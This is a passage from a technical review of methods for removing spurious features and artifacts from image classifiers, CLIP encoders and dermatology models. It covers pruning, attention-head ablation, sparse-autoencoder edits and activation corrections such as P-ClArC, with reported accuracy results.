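On the digits, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every image had the artifact. Every method removed most of this loss, and the two pruning methods removed nearly all of it.

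The skin lesions were harder, and no method removed the patch's influence completely. PCA-EGEM kept its accuracy on clean images and was the only method to improve accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on patched images almost exactly where it was. A patch that never appears in the training images doesn't affect the loss, so training has little reason to unlearn it. (A later section covers other corrections for skin images.)

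PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on the carton tasks, except with envelopes, where fine-tuning did better. On the mountain-bike task, no method beat the original network when every image had the grey frame. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had done so little harm that the drawbacks of pruning outweighed the benefit. Each ImageNet task had only 100 test images, so small differences there mean little.

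Methods that change only the last layer may also act too late, because for the skin lesions and the mountain bikes, images with and without the artifact were easiest to tell apart in layers close to the input. Editing only the final embedding has the same limitation.

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive ones. When every test review contained the sentence, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning with 2,000 clean reviews raised this accuracy to 88.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%.

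### Choosing how much to prune

The strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the user has no images with the artifact and so can't measure whether the pruning has worked. Picking the value with the best accuracy on clean images would favour pruning as little as possible.

Linhardt and colleagues instead try a range of pruning strengths and keep the strongest one whose accuracy on held-out clean images is at most $s$ percent below the original. They use $s = 5$ for their main results and recommend a value between 1 and 5. As $s$ grows, the accuracy gap between clean and contaminated images first shrinks or stays small, and then both accuracies fall as pruning affects features that the task needs.

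To avoid searching over a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, they use one number, $\alpha$, which sets a ceiling on the average factor in layer $l$ of the $L$ layers they edit:

$$\tau_l=1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{l-1}{L-1}$$

The ceiling is 1 at the first layer, where no pruning is required, and $\alpha$ at the last, so pruning gets stronger with depth. This may be a poor match for the patches and grey frames, which were easiest to detect in the early layers, and might be one reason those artifacts were hard to remove.

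With as few as 25 clean images per class, pruning usually still made the network more robust, but it tended to reduce accuracy on clean images because so few images don't contain all the features the task requires.

### Rare features that the task needs

Exposure minimization doesn't distinguish a spurious feature from a valid one that seldom appears in the clean images. In the table of factors above, the unit active on 2% of images lost 83% of its strength, but it could be detecting a rare but real sign of disease.

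In a test on CelebA, Linhardt and colleagues pruned a hair-colour classifier using 200 images each of blond and non-blond people, chosen because the explanations highlighted the hair. The original classifier had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and pruning greatly reduced this effect. The pruned classifier recognised many more blond people in groups the original had often missed, such as men and people wearing neckties. However, it recognised fewer blond people who wore hats or whose photographs were blurry, because their hair was hard to see and pruning had removed the weaker cues that the classifier would otherwise have used.

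This matters more for a shared encoder. In the CelebA test, the accepted loss of 5% led to $\alpha = 0.01$, so the factors in the last edited layer averaged at most 0.01. At most 2% of that layer's components can have kept even half their strength. That may be enough to decide whether hair is blond, but probably too little would remain for another classifier to recognize hats or eyeglasses from the same layer. All the main tests pruned a network for a single task. Pruning an encoder that several teams share would require clean images that cover every team's current and future tasks.

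SubDistill also aims to spare a task's relevant features. It trains a small "student" model to copy only the parts of a large model that matter for one task. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) found that SubDistill students matched the large model's explanations better than other students did, especially with only 25% of the training data. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) then trained students on bird images contaminated with handwritten digits that matched the class. The SubDistill student still focused on the birds, while the others focused mainly on the top-left corner. This protects against flaws in the new training data, but if the large model itself relies on a spurious feature such as a logo,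 the student may well copy that too.

### What heatmaps miss

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a model's prediction, but this doesn't always identify the feature the model uses. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution can miss reliance on size, position or colour, and can't highlight something that is absent. One of their datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles. A follicle's growth stage depends on its layers of cells but also correlates with its size, so a heatmap that highlights the follicle is compatible with the model using either feature.

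Their alternative generates counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered until the classifier's prediction changes. If the only change is a larger follicle, a teacher marks it as irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. On tissue images with a strong correlation between hospital and diagnosis, this raised the average accuracy across groups from 70.6% to 75.2% for a linear classifier on UNI, a foundation model for pathology. The method doesn't change the encoder, so each new classifier needs its own correction. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which a real user wouldn't have.

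Finding flaws by sorting heatmaps is also less reliable than the CLIP example might suggest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, grouped similar explanations automatically so that a person could label a whole cluster as valid or spurious. The clusters were too poor to use for four of the nine dataset versions. Some of the other versions needed so much tuning that a person who didn't already know about the artifact might have missed it. Correction with counterfactuals had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine, although Bender helped develop that method. Neither paper tested exposure minimization.

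*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) also aims to find and reduce shortcuts that are not known in advance. The newest approach, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), searches a large set of learned directions in an encoder's embedding space. It moves an image's embedding along one direction at a time, turns the result back into an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the most active direction represented trains in general and did not explain the classifier's decision, but the search found that railway tracks and graffiti were spurious cues.

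The pictures also showed that some of the directions' automatic names were inaccurate. The direction called "tracks" represented a view straight down a receding track, and one called "bin" changed the body of the car, which is valid evidence. Pruning by name alone could therefore have removed the wrong direction. Retraining the classifier with counterfactuals for the tracks direction raised average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, again without changing the encoder.

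## Removing attention heads and learned concepts

Kauffmann and colleagues removed text-responsive feature maps from the ResNet version of CLIP. In CLIP's vision transformers, the embedding is a sum of many contributions, so an edit can leave out those that carry the spurious feature. A related approach learns a dictionary of concepts and rebuilds each embedding without the spurious concepts.

### The embedding as a sum of heads

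A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. It adds one extra token, the class token, whose final value becomes the embedding. Each layer has a dozen or more attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens and adds the result to the class token. A small neural network, the MLP, then adds its own contribution. Apart from a rescaling, the final embedding is

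$$x=c_0+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\sum_l m_l$$

where $c_0$ comes from the initial class token, $c_{l,h}$ from head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ from that layer's MLP.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, tested the MLP and attention terms by mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. Replacing every MLP term in ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, so they had only the 64 heads in those four layers left to examine.

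The TextSpan algorithm describes each attention head with sentences from a pool of 3,498 that ChatGPT wrote. It picks the sentence whose embedding captures the most variation in the head's output, projects that direction out, and repeats. The top five sentences for one head were all about letters, such as "A photo with the letter V", and those for another all named places.

To reduce the background bias on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues used these descriptions to identify the heads that dealt with location, then mean-ablated them. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

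| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best trial | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The 25-point gain with ViT-L/14 is large. The best random trial gained 10 points, so a 10-point gain doesn't prove that the descriptions picked out the right heads. The edit also lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water by 5.6 points with ViT-B/16 and 7.5 points with ViT-H/14, but by only 1 point with ViT-L/14.

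Removing a head differs from projecting out a direction. In the earlier two-axis example, the waterbird on land has the embedding (0.5, −0.8). Suppose three heads contribute (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, −0.6) and (−0.1, −0.3) to it, and the second is a "location" head whose average output is zero. Removing that head leaves (0.4, −0.2) and raises the waterbird score from −0.08 to 0.20. Some background remains because the third head also carries it, and some evidence about the bird is lost because the location head carried a little of it. Projection would leave (0.5, 0) and a score of 0.40, but only if the user knew the exact background direction.

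### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Many heads don't fit a single label. For example, the top descriptions of one ViT-L/14 head include dogs, toddlers and "Serene waterfront scene". In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead find heads by comparing correct and incorrect predictions. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses validation images whose background conflicts with the bird, so it normally needs labels for both the bird and the background.

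For each image, the method finds the head with the largest effect on the choice between the two classes. It treats a head as spurious if it ranks first more often among misclassified images than among correctly classified ones, and as a class head if the reverse is true. The method then mean-ablates the spurious heads. It also strengthens the class heads along text directions that describe real differences between the birds, as RoboShot does for the whole embedding. In ViT-L/14, it edits one spurious head and two class heads out of 384.

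The comparison below shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Remove location heads named by TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Remove spurious heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen class heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Remove spurious heads and strengthen class heads | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
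| Same two steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Calibrated projection of the prompts | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the class heads. Strengthening the whole embedding in the same way gave only 42.8% to 45.6%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that editing specific heads generally works better than editing the whole representation. Their results for removal alone don't support this, because calibrated projection did better than head removal on two of the three models, although projection failed badly on ViT-H/14.

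Yeo and colleagues also trained a small network on the embeddings, giving extra weight to birds on unusual backgrounds, and then edited the attention heads without retraining the network. The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 86.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 81.6% to 89.6% with ViT-L/14.

They also looked for the heads that CLIP uses to recognize the background, and these were different from the heads behind the mistakes. Ablating the background heads made it much harder for CLIP to recognize the background, while ablating the heads behind the mistakes had a smaller effect. The heads behind the mistakes seem to link the background to the bird rather than represent the background. That makes them a better target in a shared encoder, because other tasks may need the background. For gender and occupation, however, the two sets of heads were the same.

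### Heads that respond to text

Writing the wrong label on an object can make CLIP classify the object by the label, which researchers call a typographic attack. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defend against it by removing the attention heads that pass text to the class token. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image went to that area. They then removed heads one at a time, starting with the one that gave the text area the largest share. They skipped any head whose removal didn't improve accuracy under attack, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point.

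Hufe and colleagues removed at most 10.1% of the heads. Across five model sizes, this raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on a version of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with misleading text added to the images. On ordinary images, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified aircraft models. They also tested a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and removing heads recovered up to 19.3%.

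The method may also help with logos and watermarks that were not intended as attacks. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended more to the image when it contained text, including watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet photographs. But the edit changes only what these heads add to the class token. The patch tokens still encode the text, and many systems that connect CLIP to a language model use those tokens.

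In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find the heads that respond to text without using class labels. They learn a separate dictionary of concepts for each head and examine the images that activate each concept. Images that share an object have similar representations in CLIP, but images that share only a word often don't, so low similarity among a concept's images suggests that the head responds to text. A second score measures how strongly patches with added text activate the concept.

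Liu and colleagues keep these heads but shift the heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general image classification by at most 1%. One version edits a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images, which nearly eliminates that loss. This preserves accuracy on images without text, but it doesn't help with tasks that require reading, because the edit applies when an image contains text.

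### Rebuilding an embedding from 50 concepts

A dictionary can also be learned from the final embeddings, without access to the encoder's layers. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of embeddings. These directions often mix unrelated content, so the method then applies a Varimax rotation, which rotates them together until each image has large values for a few concepts and near-zero values for the rest.

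Zhao and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions by comparing them with randomly rotated copies. The embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies, but those of white-noise images did not.

If $y_1,\dots,y_{50}$ are the resulting concept directions and $S$ is the set of spurious ones, the edited embedding is

$$x'=\sum_{j\notin S}(y_j\cdot x)\,y_j$$

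(This omits a rescaling of the data before the decomposition.) The formula is an orthogonal projection that deletes the spurious concepts and everything outside the 50 directions. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so rebuilding them from 50 directions discards 462 dimensions even if no concept is removed. Varimax only rotates directions within the same 50-dimensional space, so it doesn't affect that loss, but it determines what removing one concept deletes.

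The method chooses the spurious concepts on Waterbirds by matching each concept with sentences that combine a bird and a background. A concept counts as spurious if its best matches share a background but name different birds. The user has to name the spurious feature, as in the text-guided edits, but the directions come from images.

Zhao and colleagues tested rebuilding embeddings with and without the spurious concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, with average accuracy in brackets, and overall accuracy for iWildCam. The CelebA task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious feature is eyeglasses rather than gender. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, and the spurious feature is location.

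| Embedding | Waterbirds | CelebA | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1% (84.8%) | 74.2% (81.2%) | 6.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 39.0% (85.5%) | 74.9% (78.1%) | 3.8% |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 60.7% (89.6%) | 75.1% (82.6%) | 18.8% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises by 22.6 points, 0.9 from rebuilding and 21.7 from removal. On CelebA, removal adds just 0.2 points to worst-group accuracy, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is slightly larger than before the edit.

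The higher accuracy on iWildCam could come mostly from guessing a common class more often. Recall averaged over the 182 classes rose from 0.002 to 0.006, but a classifier that gave the same answer for every photograph would score 1/182, or about 0.0055.

### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary, usually for activations inside the encoder. It approximates an activation $a$ as a sum of a limited number of feature directions $n_j$:

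$$a=b+\sum_j f_j(a)\,n_j+\varepsilon(a)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $f_j(a)$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is the reconstruction error. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 49,152 features for the 768-dimensional activations of ViT-B/32. They set a feature to zero if its average strength was higher by more than a threshold when the spurious attribute was present, and they chose the threshold using validation images.

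In a strict version, the choice had to maximize both overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, accuracy in the other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4%. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy in any layer. In this CelebA task, gender is the label and blond hair is the spurious feature.

| Edit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 77.8% |
| Selected features off, strict | 24.6% | 81.1% |
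| Selected features off, relaxed | 36.6% | 86.7% |
| Random features off, relaxed | 22.6% | 78.9% |
| Selected original units off, relaxed | 22.4% | 80.6% |

The selected features did better than random features or the network's own units, so the dictionary seems to isolate the cue more precisely. But the gains are small for such a flexible method. The strict version changed nothing on Waterbirds in about half the layers, and the relaxed version's best score is below the 38.1% that Zhao and colleagues measured for an unedited ViT-B/32. The CelebA percentages move in steps of 1/180, which suggests that the strict version's gain is six images. These gains are also the best from many layers and autoencoders, so a user should expect smaller ones.

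The same approach worked better against misleading text. Switching off 495 features in the last layer raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

Reconstruction error can do more harm than the features themselves. Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders with 64 active features per token explained only 68% to 83% of the variance in the activations, and reconstructing the activations would discard the rest. The damage also depends on the layer. Among the autoencoders for MLP outputs, one that explained 82% of the variance in layer 1 raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 4.52, while one that explained 77% in layer 5 raised it only to 3.47.

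An edit can avoid this by subtracting the unwanted features from the original activation, which keeps $\varepsilon(a)$. In Joseph and colleagues' experiments, switching off random features left accuracy exactly unchanged in most layers, so they probably used this method.

It is also unclear whether the features represent real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared some of Joseph and colleagues' CLIP autoencoders to untrained ones with random weights. Among rarely active features, some in layers 3 and 9 showed clear concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the trained autoencoders were not always clearly different from the random ones. The best Waterbirds result came from layer 5. This ambiguity doesn't invalidate the result, but it is a reason to test what a feature does before trusting its name.

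### Compared with removing one direction

| Edit | Access it needs | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Embeddings, plus prompts or labels | Everything along that direction, whichever part of the encoder produced it |
| Attention head | The internals of a vision transformer | One head's contribution, which can span dozens of directions |
| Spectral concept | A collection of embeddings, plus text to name the concepts | One learned direction, plus everything outside the dictionary |
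| Autoencoder feature | Internal activations and a trained autoencoder | One feature's contribution at one layer |

A linear probe may still find the spurious feature after heads are removed or features are switched off, because other parts of the encoder may also carry it. Erasing the difference of means with LEACE guarantees that a linear probe can't find it in the images used to fit LEACE. Of these four methods, only single directions and spectral concepts can be used when the encoder is available only through a service that returns embeddings.

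A larger dictionary allows more precise edits, but editing with a small one can remove much of the embedding. Zhao and colleagues kept only 5% of the original dimensions in their edited CelebA embeddings. Removing this much creates the same problem for a shared encoder as heavy pruning does.

Yeo and colleagues' results on CounterAnimal show that the location heads carried more than the background. This dataset has photographs of animals in unusual habitats, and the classifier must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing the location heads that TextSpan identified lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points across the three models, whereas removing only background information should have raised it. Calibrated projection lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 6.1 points. Locate-Then-Correct raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points, using the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds.

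## Correcting ruler, patch and skin-marker artifacts in dermatology classifiers

Dermatologists often photograph a mole through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that rests on the skin. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the largest public archive of such images. Many of them contain artifacts such as a ruler, a plaster, ink from a surgical marker, a dark ring from the lens or a bright reflection. These artifacts tend to appear with particular diagnoses, so a classifier can learn to classify a lesion as benign because it has a plaster next to it.

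Researchers have tried to correct for these artifacts at every stage, from cropping the photograph to editing the network's activations. Most worked with networks trained for skin diagnosis rather than shared encoders.

### Which artifacts go with which diagnoses

In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 dataset for artifacts and made masks that mark the affected pixels. They found dark rings or corners (vignetting) in 9,187 images (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%).

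Each artifact correlates with diagnosis for a different reason. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers. The shape of the dark ring differs between devices, so it reveals which clinic took the photograph, and clinics see different mixes of patients. Plasters, which some papers call band-aids or colour patches, are the most extreme case. In the ISIC 2019 labels used by Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, they occur only beside nevi, the common benign moles. To measure how a plaster changes a melanoma's embedding, researchers therefore have to paste plasters into melanoma images.

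It isn't always clear which diagnoses an artifact is linked to. Pahde and colleagues describe skin markers as appearing beside malignant lesions, while Bareeva and colleagues link them to nevi and benign keratoses, two benign classes in the same dataset. Anyone planning a correction should therefore check which classes the artifact appears with in their own training images.

### Evidence that classifiers use the artifacts

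*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports the clearest test, which used real ink. Researchers photographed 107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs by hand. The classifier was a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

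| Photographs | Melanomas caught | Benign nevi called melanoma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The skin-marker ink more than tripled the false positives. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so their appearance can't explain the change. Heatmaps also highlighted the blue marks. The researchers suggest that the training set contained more marked melanomas than marked nevi.

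Plasters cause the opposite and more dangerous error. Bareeva and colleagues cite a study by Rieger and colleagues in which melanoma classifiers treated plasters as evidence against cancer. A patient with a plaster near a melanoma could wrongly be told they don't have cancer.

Artifacts alone may even be enough for a classifier to perform well. According to Attia and Mukherjee, Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the lesion erased, and it still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. That classifier could only have used information from outside the lesion.

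*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) presents a method for searching a network's units with text prompts. For each unit, SemanticLens collects the image regions that activate it most, embeds them with a CLIP-type model and averages the embeddings. The paper applies the method to a VGG-16 network trained to separate melanomas from other lesions, using a CLIP model trained on skin images. The search found one unit for measurement scale bars, one for blue plasters and one for reddened skin. The network relied strongly on the plaster and red-skin units when it predicted "not melanoma", and it used the scale-bar unit slightly more for melanoma.

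### Detectable artifacts that the classifier ignores

An artifact can be visible in a network's activations without affecting its diagnosis. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common auditing methods can distinguish artifacts that affect the diagnosis from those that don't. VGG-16 networks were trained on versions of ISIC 2019 in which 0% to 90% of the melanoma images had an added black ring, like the view through a microscope. The 0% network had no rings in its training images, so it can't have learned to rely on them.

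They then audited this clean network on sets of images in which the correlation between rings and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe assigned the ring more importance, up to 12% of the total across all concepts. Two kinds of concept activation vector also gave the ring high scores. All three methods detected a pattern in the audit images that was unrelated to what the network had learned.

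Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the labelled concepts and the diagnosis together. It finds the combinations of concepts that covary most with a layer's activations, then divides the explained variance among the concepts. When two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON attributes it to the one with the larger weight. ICON gave the ring less than 1% importance in the clean network's last two layers. In the networks trained with rings, the ring's share of the output rose to 43% as rings became more common.

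Early layers of the clean network represented the ring, but later layers filtered it out. Editing the early layers would therefore have risked damaging useful features to remove something harmless. ICON assumes linear encoding and can't find an artifact that nobody has labelled.

### Cropping, masking and repainting

The simplest correction is to keep the artifact out of the image. Cropping worked very well in the surgical-marker test, but it must have done more than remove ink, because the cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked originals. It may also have removed other distractions, or made the lesion easier to assess by filling the frame with it.

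Cropping can't remove ink or hair that lies on the lesion, and it discards the surrounding skin. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* notes that sun damage and other pigmented spots nearby are hard to judge when an image shows little surrounding skin.

Masking removes only the artifact's pixels. Wegley and colleagues drew the ink and vignetting masks by hand. For hair and rulers, they used a network called ChimeraNet and corrected its masks manually. In an earlier test, ChimeraNet labelled 98.2% of pixels correctly, but this overstates how well it finds hair and rulers, because they cover little of most images. The overlap between predicted and true masks, divided by their combined area, was 0.65. They didn't train a diagnostic classifier on the masked images, so the benefit is still unmeasured.

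A mask can also become a new artifact. If a black strip replaces every ruler, the strip is correlated with melanoma just as the ruler was. The replacement has to look like ordinary skin or appear equally often with every diagnosis.

Attia and Mukherjee's method, CAMEO, repaints everything around the lesion:

1. It computes heatmaps of what the classifier uses and checks whether they stay the same when the image changes imperceptibly.
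2. It removes the ruler from the heatmaps, since rulers attract attention, and combines the maps into a mask of the lesion.
3. It keeps the lesion and replaces the background with textured synthetic skin in one of six tones.
4. It retrains the classifier on the result.

On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin images, this cut background-driven errors by a factor of nearly four without changing accuracy. The choice of skin tones mattered little because the gain came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis. But a flat, untextured background eliminated the robustness.

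The fourfold figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the test also replaced backgrounds with synthetic skin, much as the training did. The masks are also rough. Their overlap with dermatologists' outlines was 0.42 on the measure used for ChimeraNet, so the repainting must sometimes cover part of the lesion or leave some of the original background.

Another way to retrain is to add artifacts at random, so that they no longer predict the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues deleted the training images that contained artifacts, then pasted artifacts onto the remaining images at random. They compared this with pruning the 40 units they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the network's second-to-last layer. Both methods raised accuracy on clean images, especially on melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

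Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artifacts. When Dreyer and colleagues added a reddish tint to the test images, the pruned network still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma. Pruning the units found to respond to an artifact evidently leaves others that carry it. Linhardt and colleagues similarly found that exposure minimization reduced the influence of coloured patches on ISIC images but didn't eliminate it.

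### Penalties during training

A training penalty leaves the images alone and discourages the network from using the artifact. The method "right for the right reasons" needs a mask $m$ that is 1 on the artifact's pixels and 0 elsewhere. In the form that Pahde and colleagues give, it adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_x\log f(x)\circ m\bigr\rVert^2$$

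The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how much the prediction $f(x)$ would change if each pixel changed slightly, and $\circ$ multiplies it by the mask at each pixel. The penalty is therefore zero if small changes to the ruler don't affect the prediction. Rieger and colleagues use the same idea but replace the gradient with contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a chosen group of pixels contributes to the prediction.

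Both versions need a mask for every affected training image, and these masks take a lot of work to make. They also can't handle an artifact that has no location, such as a colour shift from a different camera. When an artifact covers part of the lesion, masking it forces the network to ignore that part of the lesion too.

A later version, RR-ClArC, penalizes a direction in the network's activations instead of a region of the image. If $a$ is the vector of activations, $\tilde f$ the part of the network after that layer and $v$ the artifact's direction, the penalty is

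$$\bigl(\nabla_a\tilde f(a)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The penalty needs only a yes-or-no artifact label for each image, from which the user estimates $v$. For a linear probe on a frozen encoder, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$, so the penalty is $(w\cdot v)^2$, which pushes the weights to be perpendicular to the artifact's direction. With a very large $\lambda$, the result is the same as training the probe on embeddings with $v$ projected out. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the probe use the direction somewhat if it helps the diagnosis enough. Because the penalty changes only the probe, one team can correct its own probe without changing the embeddings that other teams use.

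Adversarial unlearning tries to remove the artifact from the embedding itself during training. A second classifier $d$ tries to detect the artifact from the encoder's output $e(x)$, and the encoder learns to defeat it while still serving the diagnostic classifier $c$:

$$\min_{e,\,c}\ \max_{d}\ L_{\text{diagnosis}}\bigl(c(e(x)),y\bigr)-\lambda\,L_{\text{artifact}}\bigl(d(e(x)),t\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the diagnosis and $t$ is 1 if the image has the artifact. Training often uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the artifact classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

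Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei applied adversarial unlearning to melanoma classifiers. Attia and Mukherjee used gradient reversal as a baseline for removing background skin tone, and reported that CAMEO matched or exceeded it over five training runs. Adversarial unlearning trains against a concept classifier, which didn't fully remove the concept in tests by Kumar and colleagues. It also loses diagnostic information when it hides an artifact that is correlated with the diagnosis.

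### P-ClArC

Retraining is expensive for a large network and impossible for someone who has no access to the training data. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), a method from Anders and colleagues, edits the activations of a finished network each time it processes an image. It needs an artifact direction $v$ of length 1 and the mean activation $\bar a_-$ of images without the artifact. It then replaces the activations $a$ of every image with

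$$h(a)=a-v\,v^\top(a-\bar a_-)$$

Taking the dot product with $v$ shows what this does:

$$v^\top h(a)=v^\top a-\bigl(v^\top a-v^\top\bar a_-\bigr)=v^\top\bar a_-$$

P-ClArC sets every image's component along $v$ to the average for images without the artifact. It makes the smallest change to the activations that achieves this.

Plain projection would set the component to zero instead. The difference matters because the later layers stay fixed and have learned to expect typical values. Suppose the component along the reflection direction averages 2 in clean images and a reflection raises it to 5:

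| Image | Before | Plain projection | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean image of pale skin | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Image with a reflection | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Plain projection gives the later layers a value they may rarely have seen, even for a typical clean image. P-ClArC leaves that image unchanged. If the next layer is a fixed linear classifier, the two edits differ only by a constant added to each class's score, which can still change the prediction. A retrained probe would adjust its bias to offset the constant, so the choice of edit wouldn't matter.

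The second row shows the problem with both edits. Clean ISIC images vary considerably along the reflection direction, which also picks up pale skin and white patches, and P-ClArC erases that variation along with the reflection. P-ClArC assumes that adding the artifact raises the component along $v$ and that all other features are perpendicular to $v$. If this were true, clean images would all have the same value along $v$ and the edit wouldn't affect them.

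For several artifacts, the directions become the columns of a matrix $V$, and $\bar a_-$ is the mean over images with none of them:

$$h(a)=a-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-\bar a_-)$$

### What P-ClArC did to clean images

Bareeva and colleagues applied this formula after the last convolutional layer of three networks trained on ISIC 2019. They suppressed plasters, skin markers and reflections together, using difference-of-means directions computed from images with artifacts pasted in. On clean images, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet18, from 79.5% to 63.8% for VGG16 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0.

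The F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, show how bad the last result is. For EfficientNet-B0, F1 fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that gave every image the same diagnosis, and was right for 51.5% of them, would also score 8.5%. It would find every image with that diagnosis, but only 51.5% of its predictions would be right, so its F1 for that class would be $2\times0.515/(1+0.515)=0.68$. Its F1 for the other seven classes would be zero, which makes the average over all eight 8.5%. The edited network must have been giving nearly every image the same diagnosis, presumably nevus, the largest class.

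### Correcting only the images that need it

Most images contain none of the three artifacts, so editing every image does a lot of unnecessary harm. Bareeva and colleagues therefore developed a reactive version, R-ClArC, which first runs the network normally and then selects which artifacts, if any, to suppress. If it selects any, it reruns the later layers with the corrected activations.

The class condition uses the network's initial prediction to determine which artifacts R-ClArC suppresses. Plasters can cause the network to wrongly predict nevus, so R-ClArC suppresses them only when the network has predicted nevus. It suppresses reflections when the prediction is benign keratosis, and skin markers when it is either class. This requires no artifact detector, but it still edits many clean images because the network often predicts nevus.

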